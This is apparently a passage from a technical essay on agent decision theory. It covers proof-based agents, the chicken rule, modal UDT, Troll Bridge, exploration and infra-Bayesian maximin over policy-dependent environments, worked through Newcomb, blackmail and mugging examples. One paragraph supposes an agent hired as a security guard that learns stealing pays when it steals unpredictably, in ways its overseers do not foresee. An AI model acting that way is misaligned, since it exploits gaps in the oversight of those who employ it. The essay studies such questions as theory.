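Löb's theorem can also be useful to agents. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. A program called DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. If such a proof existed, both programs would find it and cooperate,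 so the claim it proves would be true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that the proof does exist. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of such programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each proof, although some outcomes still depend on an open question about proof lengths. The circularity does no harm here because DupocBot only needs a proof of what its opponent will do, and does not rely on a claim about an act that nobody performs.

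### Acting against one's own predictions

A spurious proof about the $10 relies on the agent not taking it. To prevent such proofs, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which presents an idea of Vladimir Nesov and Slepnev, adds a step at the start of the agent's program. If PA proves that the agent does not take some act, the agent takes that act immediately. People call this the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other.

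Suppose that PA proved "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". From the text of the world program, PA also proves "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 10". PA would then prove that A does not output 10. But the chicken rule would make the agent output 10, so PA would have proved something false. This cannot happen if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The only payoff that PA can prove for taking the $10 bill is therefore $10, and the agent takes it. The same argument shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

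The main drawback is that no real program can follow the rule. The agent has to know whether a proof exists in PA, however long, and no program can decide this in general. Nesov and Slepnev therefore give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given program ever stops. Without an oracle, the agent has to limit the length of its search, and the decision problem doesn't determine that limit. Even with an oracle, the agent is stuck if PA proves no payoff for one of the acts.

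There is also something odd about how the agent imagines the acts it rejects. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so as far as PA can tell, it might be inconsistent and prove that the agent does not take the $5. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $5. This is the only way of taking the $5 that PA leaves open, so the agent in effect imagines a world in which its own logic has failed. For the two bills this makes no difference, because the payout depends only on which bill the agent takes. It can matter a great deal when something in the world responds to the agent's reasons. (The contradiction outcome in infra-Bayesianism plays a similar role to the chicken rule, since it also gives the agent an incentive to act against a prediction about itself.)

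### Modal versions and what they can guarantee

Provability logic is used to study what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). It adds to ordinary logic a symbol □, where □P means "P is provable". *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses provability logic to describe agents with oracles. The agent and the world are written as formulas that refer to each other, and a fixed point theorem guarantees that the two definitions are consistent with each other. Logicians call logics with symbols like □ modal, so an updateless agent written this way is called modal UDT.

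Modal UDT starts with the best payoff and checks, for each act in turn, whether PA proves that the act leads to this payoff. It takes the first act with such a proof. If no act has one, it moves on to the next best payoff. If it finds no proof for any payoff, it takes a default act.

With the two bills, the agent first looks for an act that provably leads to $10, and taking the $10 bill is such an act. It cannot act on a spurious proof that taking the $5 bill leads to $10. If it took the $5 bill because of that proof, then, since PA is sound, it would receive $10, which the world program does not allow. Unlike the agent that ended up with $5, which relied on a proof about the act it rejected, modal UDT relies only on a proof about the act it takes, so it does not need the chicken rule. It still needs an oracle, unless one limits the length of proofs and uses the corresponding version of Löb's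 theorem.

Modal UDT can do as well as any other agent on provably extensional problems, a large class in which PA can prove that agents who act alike receive the same payoff. For every such problem, there is a true statement that one can add to PA so that modal UDT achieves the best payoff available. This statement lists the actual payoff of each act, so the agent can prove the payoff of the best act. It cannot prove a higher payoff for any act, because it would then take that act and receive more than is possible.

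This version of the theorem assumes most of what the agent wanted to know, since the extra statement amounts to an acausal hypothesis for the problem. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves the more useful result that modal UDT does at least as well as a rival if modal UDT's axioms can prove what the rival does and receives. This does not require a special axiom for each problem. One can instead add to PA the claim that PA is consistent, then the claim that the resulting system is consistent, and so on as many times as needed.

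How many times is enough depends on the problem, and no single version of modal UDT is best on all of them. For any version, there is a problem that pays $10 for whichever of two acts that version does *not* choose on that problem, and nothing for the other. The payoff depends only on the act, so the problem is provably extensional. That version receives nothing, while an agent that always takes the other act receives $10. A version with stronger axioms can solve this problem, but it fails a similar problem built around its own choice.

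The theorem also leaves out many predictors. A predictor that fills a box only if it can *prove* that the agent will take one box may treat two one-boxers differently, because it finds a proof about one and not the other. The payoff then depends on more than the agent's act. There is a pair of such problems for which no agent written in provability logic does best on both.

### Troll Bridge

In a problem based on results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, this happens if PA is inconsistent. The agent can also wade through a stream. *Troll Bridge* gives these payoffs:

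| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Take the stream | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the act with the highest provable payoff, and takes the stream if there is a tie. PA proves that the stream gives 0, so the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives +10. PA can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then PA must have proved that crossing gives +10.
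3. These two theorems imply that the agent does not cross. But PA can also confirm that the proof of +10 exists, and so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, so crossing gives −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10, so the agent takes the stream. But if PA is consistent, as almost everyone believes, a one-line program that always crosses receives +10. An agent that adds the consistency of PA to its axioms also crosses, as the optimality theorem would suggest. However, a troll could instead test the consistency of this stronger system.

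Refusing to cross is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs. To prove the bridge safe, the agent would have to prove that its own logic is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Its reason for refusing is harder to defend, because it is certain that the bridge would explode when it ought to be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. *Troll Bridge* compares this to the smoking lesion problem, where the agent also avoids an act because it would be a bad sign. An inconsistency would make the agent cross and the bridge explode, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer.

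One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent agent can do that. The reply compares this to a chess player considering an unusual move. She should work out where the move leads, rather than assume that only a bad player would make it and that she would therefore play the rest of the game badly. Otherwise a move could look insane merely because she avoids it. The comparison describes the danger fairly, but the reader has a point about agents that never act without proof.

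Refusing to cross is much harder to excuse in an agent that can take calculated risks. Suppose the agent uses probabilities that respect every proof in PA. It crosses if its probability of crossing is zero (another form of the chicken rule), and otherwise maximises its expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If PA proves that crossing gives −10, the expected payoff of crossing is below that of the stream, so only the chicken rule could make the agent cross, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing gives −10. The argument works equally well if the explosion gives only −0.000001 and a safe crossing still gives 10. Even then, the agent is certain that crossing would set off the explosion, so it does not weigh the risk.

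This troll punishes the agent for how it decides, which Yudkowsky and Soares would call unfair. Even if the troll is unfair, the agent's reasoning is open to criticism, because the agent has no good grounds for its certainty. The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs about the two bills but not this one, and an agent without the rule needs some other way to exclude spurious proofs. Counterfactuals based on proof length also fail on Eisenstat's problem, which was originally a counterexample to them.

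### When the agent can simulate its predictor

More reasoning power can also hurt an agent in an ordinary Newcomb problem. Suppose the predictor has an hour of computing time and the agent has a year. The predictor fills the closed box only if it proves within its hour that the agent will take one box. The agent can run the predictor's whole search, and so prove either that the closed box is full or that it is empty. Either way, taking both boxes provably pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. If the predictor's logic is sound, it cannot have proved that the agent would take one box, so the closed box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

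A one-line program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because the predictor can immediately prove what the program will do. An agent too slow to run the predictor's search may do equally well if it can still prove that the prediction will match its action.

The problem resembles the transparent Newcomb problem, except that the agent calculates the contents of the box instead of seeing them. An updateless agent would therefore have to set aside what it has proved as well as what it has observed. Demski and Garrabrant list this "logical updatelessness" among the open problems of decision theory. It again raises the question of how much mathematics an updateless agent's prior should contain.

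Stronger axioms do not solve the problem. One variant of modal UDT moves to a stronger system each time it fails to find a proof. If a predictor uses a fixed system, an agent that always takes the same act can do better than this variant.

### Probabilities for unproven claims

Löb's theorem concerns proofs, so an agent that uses probabilities instead might avoid the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes this approach to the related question of when an agent will keep its own properties over time. Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions satisfactory. The paper instead sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

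An ordinary Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every mathematical truth, so if it knows its own source code, it already knows what it will do. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. For example, it can give each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about one tenth. It treats the probabilities as market prices at which simple programs bet on the claims, and it adjusts the prices so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

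An agent can use these probabilities to estimate its payoff conditional on each act. The estimates become unreliable for acts it almost never takes, because it has to divide one tiny number by another. Suppose the agent assigns a 0.01% probability to taking the $10 bill. It should also assign 0.01% to taking the bill and receiving $10. If it instead assigns 0.002% to that outcome and 0.008% to taking the bill and receiving nothing, the error is less than one part in ten thousand, but its expected payoff from taking the $10 bill falls from $10 to $2. It then prefers the $5 bill. Bets on what follows from taking the $10 bill pay out only if the agent takes it, so there is little to correct the error.

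Nor is it enough for the agent to be unsure whether its hardware works. The cosmic ray problem has the same structure as the earlier choice between $1 and $100. An agent almost always takes the left path, and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. It therefore goes left, even if the right path is better for a healthy agent. (Infra-Bayesianism has an answer that changes how the agent updates on its own act.)

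### Forced exploration

The agent can make its estimates more reliable by forcing itself to take every act now and then. In the cosmic ray problem, suppose the left path is worth 1, and the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent and −100 to a damaged one. Let r be the chance that a cosmic ray sends the agent right, and ε the chance that it goes right as an experiment. If it never goes right otherwise, its expected payoff given that it goes right is

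(10ε − 100r) / (ε + r).

Without experiments, the expected value of going right is −100. With experiments, it exceeds 1, the value of the left path, once ε, the probability that an experiment sends the agent right, is more than about 11 times r, the probability that a cosmic ray does. If cosmic rays send the agent right once in a billion choices and experiments do so once in a million, the expected value is about 9.9, and the agent learns to go right.

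The agent must not be able to predict when it will experiment. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a milder form of the chicken rule, in which an agent that is too sure it will take an action takes a different one.

Even then, an experiment only shows what happens when the agent takes an act *unpredictably*. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who would not steal. If the agent steals only in a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think it worth punishing. The agent then learns that stealing is profitable, but nobody would hire it if stealing were its policy. Similarly, a habitual one-boxer that takes both boxes by chance will find $1,001,000 if the predictor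 foresaw only its habit.

Troll Bridge has a version for such agents too, in which the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. If PA proves that crossing gives −10, the agent crosses only as an experiment or because of the chicken rule, and the bridge explodes in both cases. Löb's theorem then applies as before. An agent that learns only from experience and never looks for proofs can avoid this problem if it starts with high enough expectations of the bridge. According to *Troll Bridge*, which omits the proof, an agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, until it finds the argument from Löb's theorem and stops. Some readers doubt this because such an agent has proved only finitely many things at any given moment, and Löb's theorem in its usual form does not apply to such a limited system.

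## How can a worst-case rule over ordinary environments reproduce the dependence?

An agent that searches for proofs about its own program has to make false assumptions, which can mislead it. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, avoids this problem because the agent never examines its own program. The agent considers a collection of ordinary environments, each built by assuming a different policy for the agent, and judges every option by how badly it could turn out.

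### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy developed the theory to handle more than predictors. A Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything that could happen, and it learns from experience which one is right. If the truth is not on the list, the usual guarantees that the agent will come to predict well no longer hold. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that the truth is normally missing from the list. An agent can only work with hypotheses that take less computing than the agent itself does, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is that simple, but a world that contains the agent is not. Kosoy treats predictors as a special case of this problem. If Omega can predict the agent, the agent cannot also predict Omega, because an agent that knew the prediction could do the opposite.

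In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and the hypothesis is that every second bit is 0. The set then contains every distribution that gives those zeros probability 1, whatever probabilities it gives the other bits. The agent assumes nothing about the other bits, not even that they are random. The set must also be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members.

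Under the maximin rule, the agent scores each policy by its lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Appel and Kosoy describe this as a game against an imaginary adversary, Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the distribution that gives it the lowest expected payoff.

For example, suppose the agent thinks the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45. One ticket costs $4 and pays $10 on heads, and another costs $6 and pays $10 on tails. In the worst case, the first ticket loses $1 on average and the second loses $0.50, so the agent buys neither. An agent with a single probability p would expect to gain 10p − 4 dollars from the first ticket and 4 − 10p dollars from the second. These add up to zero, so at least one ticket would look acceptable.

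Murphy might seem to make the agent absurdly timid, since a meteor could always strike. But an infra-Bayesian agent normally has several hypotheses with a weight wᵢ for each, and Murphy can only choose within each one. If Kᵢ(π) is the set of distributions that hypothesis i allows under policy π, the value of the policy is

V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · min { E_m[u] : m in Kᵢ(π) },

where E_m[u] is the expected payoff under the distribution m. Suppose the agent gives 5% of the weight to a hypothesis under which anything at all may happen. Every policy gets the worst possible payoff there, so the hypothesis lowers every value by the same amount and has no effect on the choice.

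### One environment for each assumed policy

Appel and Kosoy's construction starts with a policy-dependent environment μ(o | h, a; π). For each deterministic policy σ, they write σ in the place of π and leave it there:

- If the agent's action a is the one that σ gives after h, the next observation o has probability μ(o | h, a; σ).
- If the agent does anything else, the history ends in the contradiction outcome, which pays at least as much as anything else in the problem.

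Call the result μ_σ. Because σ is now a constant, μ_σ responds only to the history and the latest action, which makes it an ordinary environment. The hypothesis is the set of all these environments, one for each policy. The agent assigns no probabilities to them and values a policy π at

V(π) = min over σ of E[u | π, μ_σ].

If σ is the agent's true policy, no contradiction can occur, and the expected payoff is the ex ante value of π in the original problem. If σ is some other policy, the agent may take an action that contradicts σ and collect the high payoff. Murphy wants a low payoff and so has a reason to assume the true policy.

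In Newcomb's problem the highest payoff is $1,001,000, so let the contradiction outcome pay that much:

| | One-boxing assumed | Two-boxing assumed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take closed box only | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (contradiction) | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 (contradiction) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes only the closed box. Caution alone does not favour this choice, which depends on one entry in the table. The dominance argument for two-boxing uses the same table, except that taking only the closed box yields $0 if that box is empty. One-boxing would then have a worst case of $0 and two-boxing a worst case of $1,000, so a maximin agent would take both boxes.

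Each environment μ_σ on its own passes the test for being causal. The dependence on the policy arises because Murphy picks an environment after seeing the whole policy, so two policies can have different worst cases even if they share a history. In the mugging, for example, the $10,000 can have probability 1 on tails under one policy and 0 under the other.

The agent does not try to reach the contradiction outcome, because no policy guarantees it. For every policy, the set contains an environment built on the assumption that the agent follows that policy. Experience will not refute the imaginary payoff either. As Kosoy points out on AXRP, the predictor is accurate, so the agent never sees a false prediction and never learns what would have followed one.

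### The blackmail and the mugging in dollars

In the XOR blackmail, the best outcome is to lose nothing, so the contradiction outcome is worth $0. Suppose Murphy assumes that the agent pays. Then the letter comes in the 99% of cases without termites and doesn't come in the 1% with them. An agent that pays loses $1,000 in the first case and $1,000,000 in the second, for an average payoff of −$10,990. An agent that refuses contradicts the assumption whenever the letter comes, so it loses nothing in those cases, but it still loses $1,000,000 in the other 1%, for an average payoff of −$10,000.

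If Murphy instead assumes that the agent refuses, the letter comes only when there are termites. An agent that refuses still loses $10,000 on average. An agent that pays contradicts the assumption exactly when there are termites and loses nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is $0.

| | Paying assumed | Refusing assumed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on letter | −$10,990 | $0 | −$10,990 |
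| Refuse on letter | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

If the agent refuses, both assumptions give the correct value, so it doesn't matter which one Murphy chooses.

In the counterfactual mugging, the contradiction outcome pays $10,000. Suppose the agent pays on heads. If Murphy assumes that it pays, the agent gets $4,950, the ex ante value of paying. If Murphy assumes that it refuses, the agent gets nothing on tails but contradicts the assumption on heads, so its expected payoff is ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. Now suppose the agent refuses on heads. If Murphy assumes that it pays, the agent gets $10,000 whichever way the coin lands. If Murphy assumes that it refuses, the agent gets nothing.

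| | Paying assumed | Refusing assumed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on heads | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays, and its worst-case values are the ex ante values that an updateless agent would calculate.

Murphy's two options in the first row are only $50 apart, which shows that the size of the imaginary payoff matters. Suppose that under a false assumption the agent reaches the contradiction outcome with probability c, that this outcome pays M, and that the other histories pay w on average. Murphy gains nothing from the false assumption if

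c × M + (1 − c) × w ≥ the true ex ante value of the policy.

For the policy of paying the mugger, c is ½, M is $10,000 and w is zero, so the left side is $5,000 and the right side is $4,950. If the contradiction outcome paid only $8,000, Murphy would assume a refusal and the agent would value paying at $4,000, which is $950 too low, though it would still pay.

Appel and Kosoy consider two payoffs. The first is infinite, so any positive c is enough. The second is the highest ordinary reward at every later step. They find the second more elegant mathematically, but it covers fewer problems, because a contradiction that is very unlikely or far in the future may not outweigh what Murphy gains by a false assumption. Neither payoff helps if c is zero, as it can be with a perfect predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem.

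The construction also needs the agent's policy to be deterministic. If the agent could choose between two acts by tossing a private coin, it would contradict any deterministic assumption about its choice at least half of the time. If contradictions earned infinite reward, tossing the coin would look better than any sensible policy. Appel and Kosoy therefore treat any random device as part of the environment, so that using it is an action and its result is an observation. This keeps the agent's policy deterministic, and it lets a hypothesis represent a biased device or one whose results a predictor can foresee.

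### Contradictions as missing probability

Kosoy says on AXRP that the infinite reward for proving a predictor wrong began as an ad hoc idea. It later turned out to have a more natural interpretation. Hypotheses are sets, and an empty set allows nothing to happen, so it represents an event that the hypothesis rules out as impossible. Adding members to a set can only lower its minimum or leave it unchanged, so mathematicians count the minimum of the empty set as infinite. If an action against the assumed policy leads to an empty set of possible continuations, the worst case after that action is therefore infinitely good, and the reward doesn't have to be added separately.

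In 2025 Brittany Gelb set out a version that needs no infinities. It replaces probability distributions with contributions, which are lists of non-negative numbers that may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a contradiction. Gelb counts losses instead of payoffs, on a scale from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. Murphy picks the contribution θ with the highest expected loss,

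Σₓ θ(x) · L(x),

and the agent tries to make this maximum as small as possible. Missing probability adds nothing to the sum, so it has the same effect as an outcome with a loss of zero. This is the contradiction outcome with the best payoff in the problem, now expressed as an absence.

Gelb's model keeps track of a state, which consists of an assumed policy and the observations so far. It runs as follows:

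1. Murphy chooses the assumed policy at the start, without any restriction.
2. As long as the agent's actions agree with that policy, observations arrive with the probabilities that the original problem gives for it.
3. If the agent acts against the assumed policy, all the probability on that branch disappears.
4. At the end of the round the model returns to the start, and Murphy chooses again.

In the blackmail problem, let losing $1,000,000 count as a loss of 1 and losing $1,000 as 0.001. If the agent pays and Murphy assumes it pays, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. If the agent pays but Murphy assumes it refuses, the 1% of cases with a letter are dropped and the other 99% bring no loss, so the total is 0. The maximum for paying is therefore 0.01099. If the agent refuses, both assumptions give 0.01. These are the table's values in millions of dollars, with the signs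 reversed.

Gelb calls this model a fuzzy supra-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model in which the agent sees only part of the state. A supra-POMDP replaces single probability distributions with sets of them. The sets are fuzzy because a distribution can belong to one partly. Its degree of membership is the largest fraction of it that the set contains. For example, when the agent's policy is to pay the blackmailer, the distribution that gives probability 1 to "no letter, no loss" belongs to the set to degree 0.99. An ordinary set is the special case in which every degree is 0 or 1.

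### The equivalence with updateless choice

One can also remove the contradictions by discarding, for each policy, every environment in which the agent risks a contradiction and keeping the distributions over histories that the remaining environments produce. In the mugging, this leaves one distribution for paying and one for refusing. Appel and Kosoy classify the resulting hypothesis as pseudocausal because the policy has an effect only by making some histories contradictory. Their main result about decisions concerns hypotheses in this form, which assign a set of distributions directly to each policy.

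Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments. For each policy π, collect the distributions over histories that the members of S produce under π. Appel and Kosoy show that one can always turn this collection into a proper infra-Bayesian hypothesis, provided that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present, with one common limit for all the members of S. A finite set meets this condition if each of its members does. The theorem then states that **the policies with the highest infra-Bayesian value are exactly the policies that maximise**

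min over μ in S of V_μ(π),

where V_μ(π) is the ex ante value of π in μ. (If S is infinite and has no lowest value, the greatest lower bound takes its place.) When S has a single member there is nothing to minimise over, and the rule reduces to choosing the policy with the best ex ante value, as an ordinary updateless agent does. The predictors in S need not be accurate.

The theorem has a short proof. By definition, the lowest expected payoff in the collection for π is the lowest V_μ(π). To get a proper hypothesis, Appel and Kosoy add weighted averages, limits, and members that are never worse than an existing one, none of which can lower this minimum. They also rescale the payoffs, which changes every policy's value by the same formula and preserves their ranking.

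The version with ordinary environments leads to the same choices under one further condition. Murphy now picks both a member μ of S and an assumed policy σ. If the agent gets infinite reward for contradicting σ, Murphy picks only a σ that the agent has no chance of contradicting. The agent's true policy π always qualifies and yields V_μ(π). The two versions therefore agree as long as no other qualifying σ yields less.

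Maximin over a set can differ sharply from an average over the same possibilities. For example, suppose again that the agent suspects the mugger of being a fraud who always announces heads. If the honest mugger and the fraud are both in S, the worst case of paying is a loss of $100 to the fraud and the worst case of refusing is $0, so the agent refuses. If they are separate weighted hypotheses, the agent pays when the honest mugger has more than about 2% of the weight, just as an updateless agent would. The theorem applies to either arrangement but gives no reason to prefer one, so the agent's designer must decide which kinds of ignorance get a weight and which Murphy may exploit.

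Kosoy claims on AXRP that updateless decision theory had no complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. McAllister's 2011 formula was precise, but it treated the probability of each run of the world under each policy as given. Appel and Kosoy add conditions under which a best policy exists, a way to combine hypotheses and a rule for updating them. Their treatment of the standard problems still assumes that the agent starts with the correct hypothesis, which they admit is a kind of cheating.

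An agent could also handle predictors by replacing Murphy's worst case with the *best* case and treating a contradiction as infinitely bad. Paying the mugger would still be worth $4,950, and refusing would still be worth nothing. If the agent instead combined the worst case with an infinitely bad contradiction, every policy would look equally bad. The reason to prefer the worst case is that if a hypothesis allows the true environment, the agent's actual expected payoff is at least the value it calculated under that hypothesis. A best-case value gives no such lower bound. This is a good reason for an agent that has to act on an incomplete model. It is a weaker one for an agent that could put sensible probabilities on what it does not know, because a worst-case rule may lead that agent to give up a large average gain to avoid a slightly worse minimum.

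### Updating without forgetting the other branches

So far the agent has chosen its whole policy in advance. An agent that decides step by step needs a way to update its hypothesis after an observation, and updating each environment in the set separately can make it abandon its best plan. Suppose the coin has landed heads in the counterfactual mugging. In the environment that assumes the agent pays, paying yields −$100 and refusing yields the contradiction payoff. In the environment that assumes it refuses, paying yields the contradiction payoff and refusing yields $0. The worst case is therefore −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent refuses, although its best plan before the toss was to pay.

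Kosoy explains on AXRP that the plan protected the agent on several branches at once, and that the separate updates throw all but one of those branches away. Appel and Kosoy therefore attach two numbers to each member of the set. One is a scale factor, which records how probable the member made the observations so far. The other is a constant, which records the expected payoff from the branches that the observations have ruled out. After heads, the calculation in the mugging becomes:

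| Assumed policy | Scale factor | Constant, from tails | Pay now | Refuse now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ | $5,000 | ½ × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 | ½ × $10,000 + $5,000 = $10,000 |
| Refuse | ½ | $0 | ½ × $10,000 + $0 = $5,000 | ½ × $0 + $0 = $0 |

The four results are the same as before the toss, so the agent pays. It knows the coin landed heads, but the $5,000 from tails still counts when Murphy compares the two assumptions.

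The constant is needed even when nothing predicts the agent. Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions, A and B, and the agent observes something that had probability 50% under A and 1% under B. If it had not made this observation, it would have received $100 under either. It now has a choice between an act that pays $80 under A and $20 under B, and another that pays $20 under A and $80 under B. With the scale factors and the constants, the first act is worth

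- 0.5 × $80 + $50 = $90 under A
- 0.01 × $20 + $99 = $99.20 under B

and the second act is worth

- 0.5 × $20 + $50 = $60 under A
- 0.01 × $80 + $99 = $99.80 under B.

The worst case is $90 for the first act and $60 for the second, so the agent takes the first, which suits the distribution that made the observation likely. Without the constants, the worst cases would be $0.20 and $0.80, both under B, so the agent would take the second act. B would determine the choice because it had made the observation so improbable.

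Appel and Kosoy prove that their update never leads the agent away from its first plan. Fix what the agent does on every history that does not pass through h, and let ρ be its policy from h onwards. Let V be the value of the whole policy before any observation and V_h the value of ρ after the update on h. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the two are related by

V(ρ together with the rest) = k + P × V_h(ρ).

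Here k is the value the whole policy would have if every history through h were worth 0. P is the difference between k and the highest value the agent could reach if every such history were worth 1. Neither number depends on ρ, so if P is positive, one way of continuing from h beats another after the update exactly when it did before the update. This property is called dynamic consistency. If P is zero, nothing that happens after h can affect the value of the whole policy, and the update is undefined.

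When the hypothesis is a single environment, P is just the probability of h, and the rule picks the same acts as ordinary Bayesian updating. In general, P is not a probability, and its values for different observations need not add up to 1. Unlike Bayes' rule, the update also requires the agent to know its own payoffs and what it would have done on the branches that did not occur, because both go into the constant. The updated hypothesis therefore mixes what the agent believes with what it wants, so two agents with the same hypothesis and the same evidence can reach different updated hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy regard a complete record of one's policy on the other branches as a theoretical ideal that real agents will not reach.

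A two-boxer may ask why an agent that has seen the coin land heads should care what its earlier self thought. Dynamic consistency does not answer this, since it means only that the update preserves the first plan, good or bad. Bayesians face a similar question about why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's prior. Dynamic consistency is useful to a designer who judges a learning agent by its expected performance from the start, because the agent will then carry out the plan that scored best. It is less appealing if the agent can later reason better than it could at the start, since it may then have good reason to revise the plan.

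### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like an evidential decision theory (EDT) agent that gives no credence to mistaken predictions. The EDT agent considers only one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty box. The contradiction outcome also removes the other two combinations, so one could suspect that Murphy and the infinite payoffs are a roundabout way of writing P(full | one-box) = 1.

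EDT and the infra-Bayesian agent choose differently in the counterfactual mugging. After seeing heads, an EDT agent conditions on that observation, so it values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, and it refuses. It refuses even if it is certain that the mugger never errs, because the prediction affects only the payoff on tails. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, because the constant still includes the value of tails. The two also differ in the XOR blackmail, where EDT pays once the letter has arrived and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

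Updateless EDT is a closer match because it conditions on the agent's whole policy and not on the observation. An updateless EDT agent that gives mistaken predictions no credence values paying the mugger at $4,950 and refusing at $0, and it refuses the blackmailer. Given the equivalence theorem, its agreement with the infra-Bayesian agent is unsurprising for a single policy-dependent environment, since both agents pick the policy with the best ex ante value. However, the evidential agent needs a probability for each of its own policies, and if it is certain that it will not adopt a policy, the payoff conditional on that policy is undefined. The infra-Bayesian agent does not need these probabilities because its hypothesis contains an environment for every policy it could adopt.

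Neither Murphy nor the contradiction outcome determines which things in the world depend on the policy. In the smoking lesion problem, if the hypothesis is an ordinary environment in which the lesion has the same probability under every policy, the agent smokes, as it would under causal decision theory. If the hypothesis instead lets the lesion vary with the assumed policy, as the contents of the closed box do, the agent refrains. The maximin rule gives the best policy under each hypothesis, so the two answers differ only because the hypotheses differ.

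## When does the worst-case method fail?

An agent that knows exactly how a predictor works can still choose badly once it turns that knowledge into a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy that Murphy may assume. This happens in the transparent Newcomb problem when the predictor never errs and fills the large box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

### A false assumption that nothing exposes

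Suppose the agent's policy is to take only the large box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty. The ex ante value of this policy is $1,000,000. Now suppose Murphy assumes that the agent always takes both. In the environment built on that assumption, the large box is empty, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Murphy's assumption is wrong only about what the agent would do if the large box were full. Since the agent never sees a full box in this environment, it has no chance of reaching the contradiction outcome.

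The table gives each policy's payoff under each assumption. Murphy can assume "one box if full" with either response to an empty box. These two assumptions share a column because their payoffs are the same.

| Agent's policy | Assumed: one box if full | Assumed: both if full, one box if empty | Assumed: always both | Worst case | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | contradiction | $0 | $1,000,000 |
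| one box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| both if full, one box if empty | contradiction | $0 | contradiction | $0 | $0 |
| always both | contradiction | contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Two policies tie for the best worst case, and one of them is to always take both boxes. The worst case depends only on the agent's response to an empty box, although its response to a full box decides whether it actually gets the million. Even an infinite contradiction payoff would not change this.

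This failure does not conflict with the theorem that infra-Bayesian choice agrees with updateless choice. The theorem concerns hypotheses that assign distributions directly to each policy, and such a hypothesis can specify that an agent with the policy "one box if full" finds a full box. Replacing that hypothesis with environments that respond only to actions introduces the error.

### The pseudocausality condition

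Appel and Kosoy identified the property that a hypothesis needs if it is to survive this replacement. Let K(π) be the set of distributions over histories that the hypothesis allows under the policy π. The hypothesis is pseudocausal if, for every two policies π and π′ and every distribution m in K(π):

**if every history with positive probability under m is compatible with π′, then m is also in K(π′).**

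If the hypothesis allows a distribution under one policy, it must also allow that distribution under any other policy that differs from the first only in situations to which the distribution gives probability zero.

The condition is necessary because an environment responds only to the agent's actions. If two policies differ only after histories that never occur in that environment, they lead to the same actions and so to the same distribution. Any hypothesis obtained from a set of environments by discarding the cases with a contradiction must therefore meet the condition. Appel and Kosoy also prove the converse. Given a pseudocausal hypothesis, one can add contradiction outcomes to get a set of environments, and discarding those outcomes returns the original hypothesis.

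Pseudocausality is a weaker condition than the earlier test for whether a hypothesis comes from an environment. To pass that test, a hypothesis must give each history compatible with two policies the same probability under both. Pseudocausality requires the two policies to agree only if every history that can occur under one is compatible with the other.

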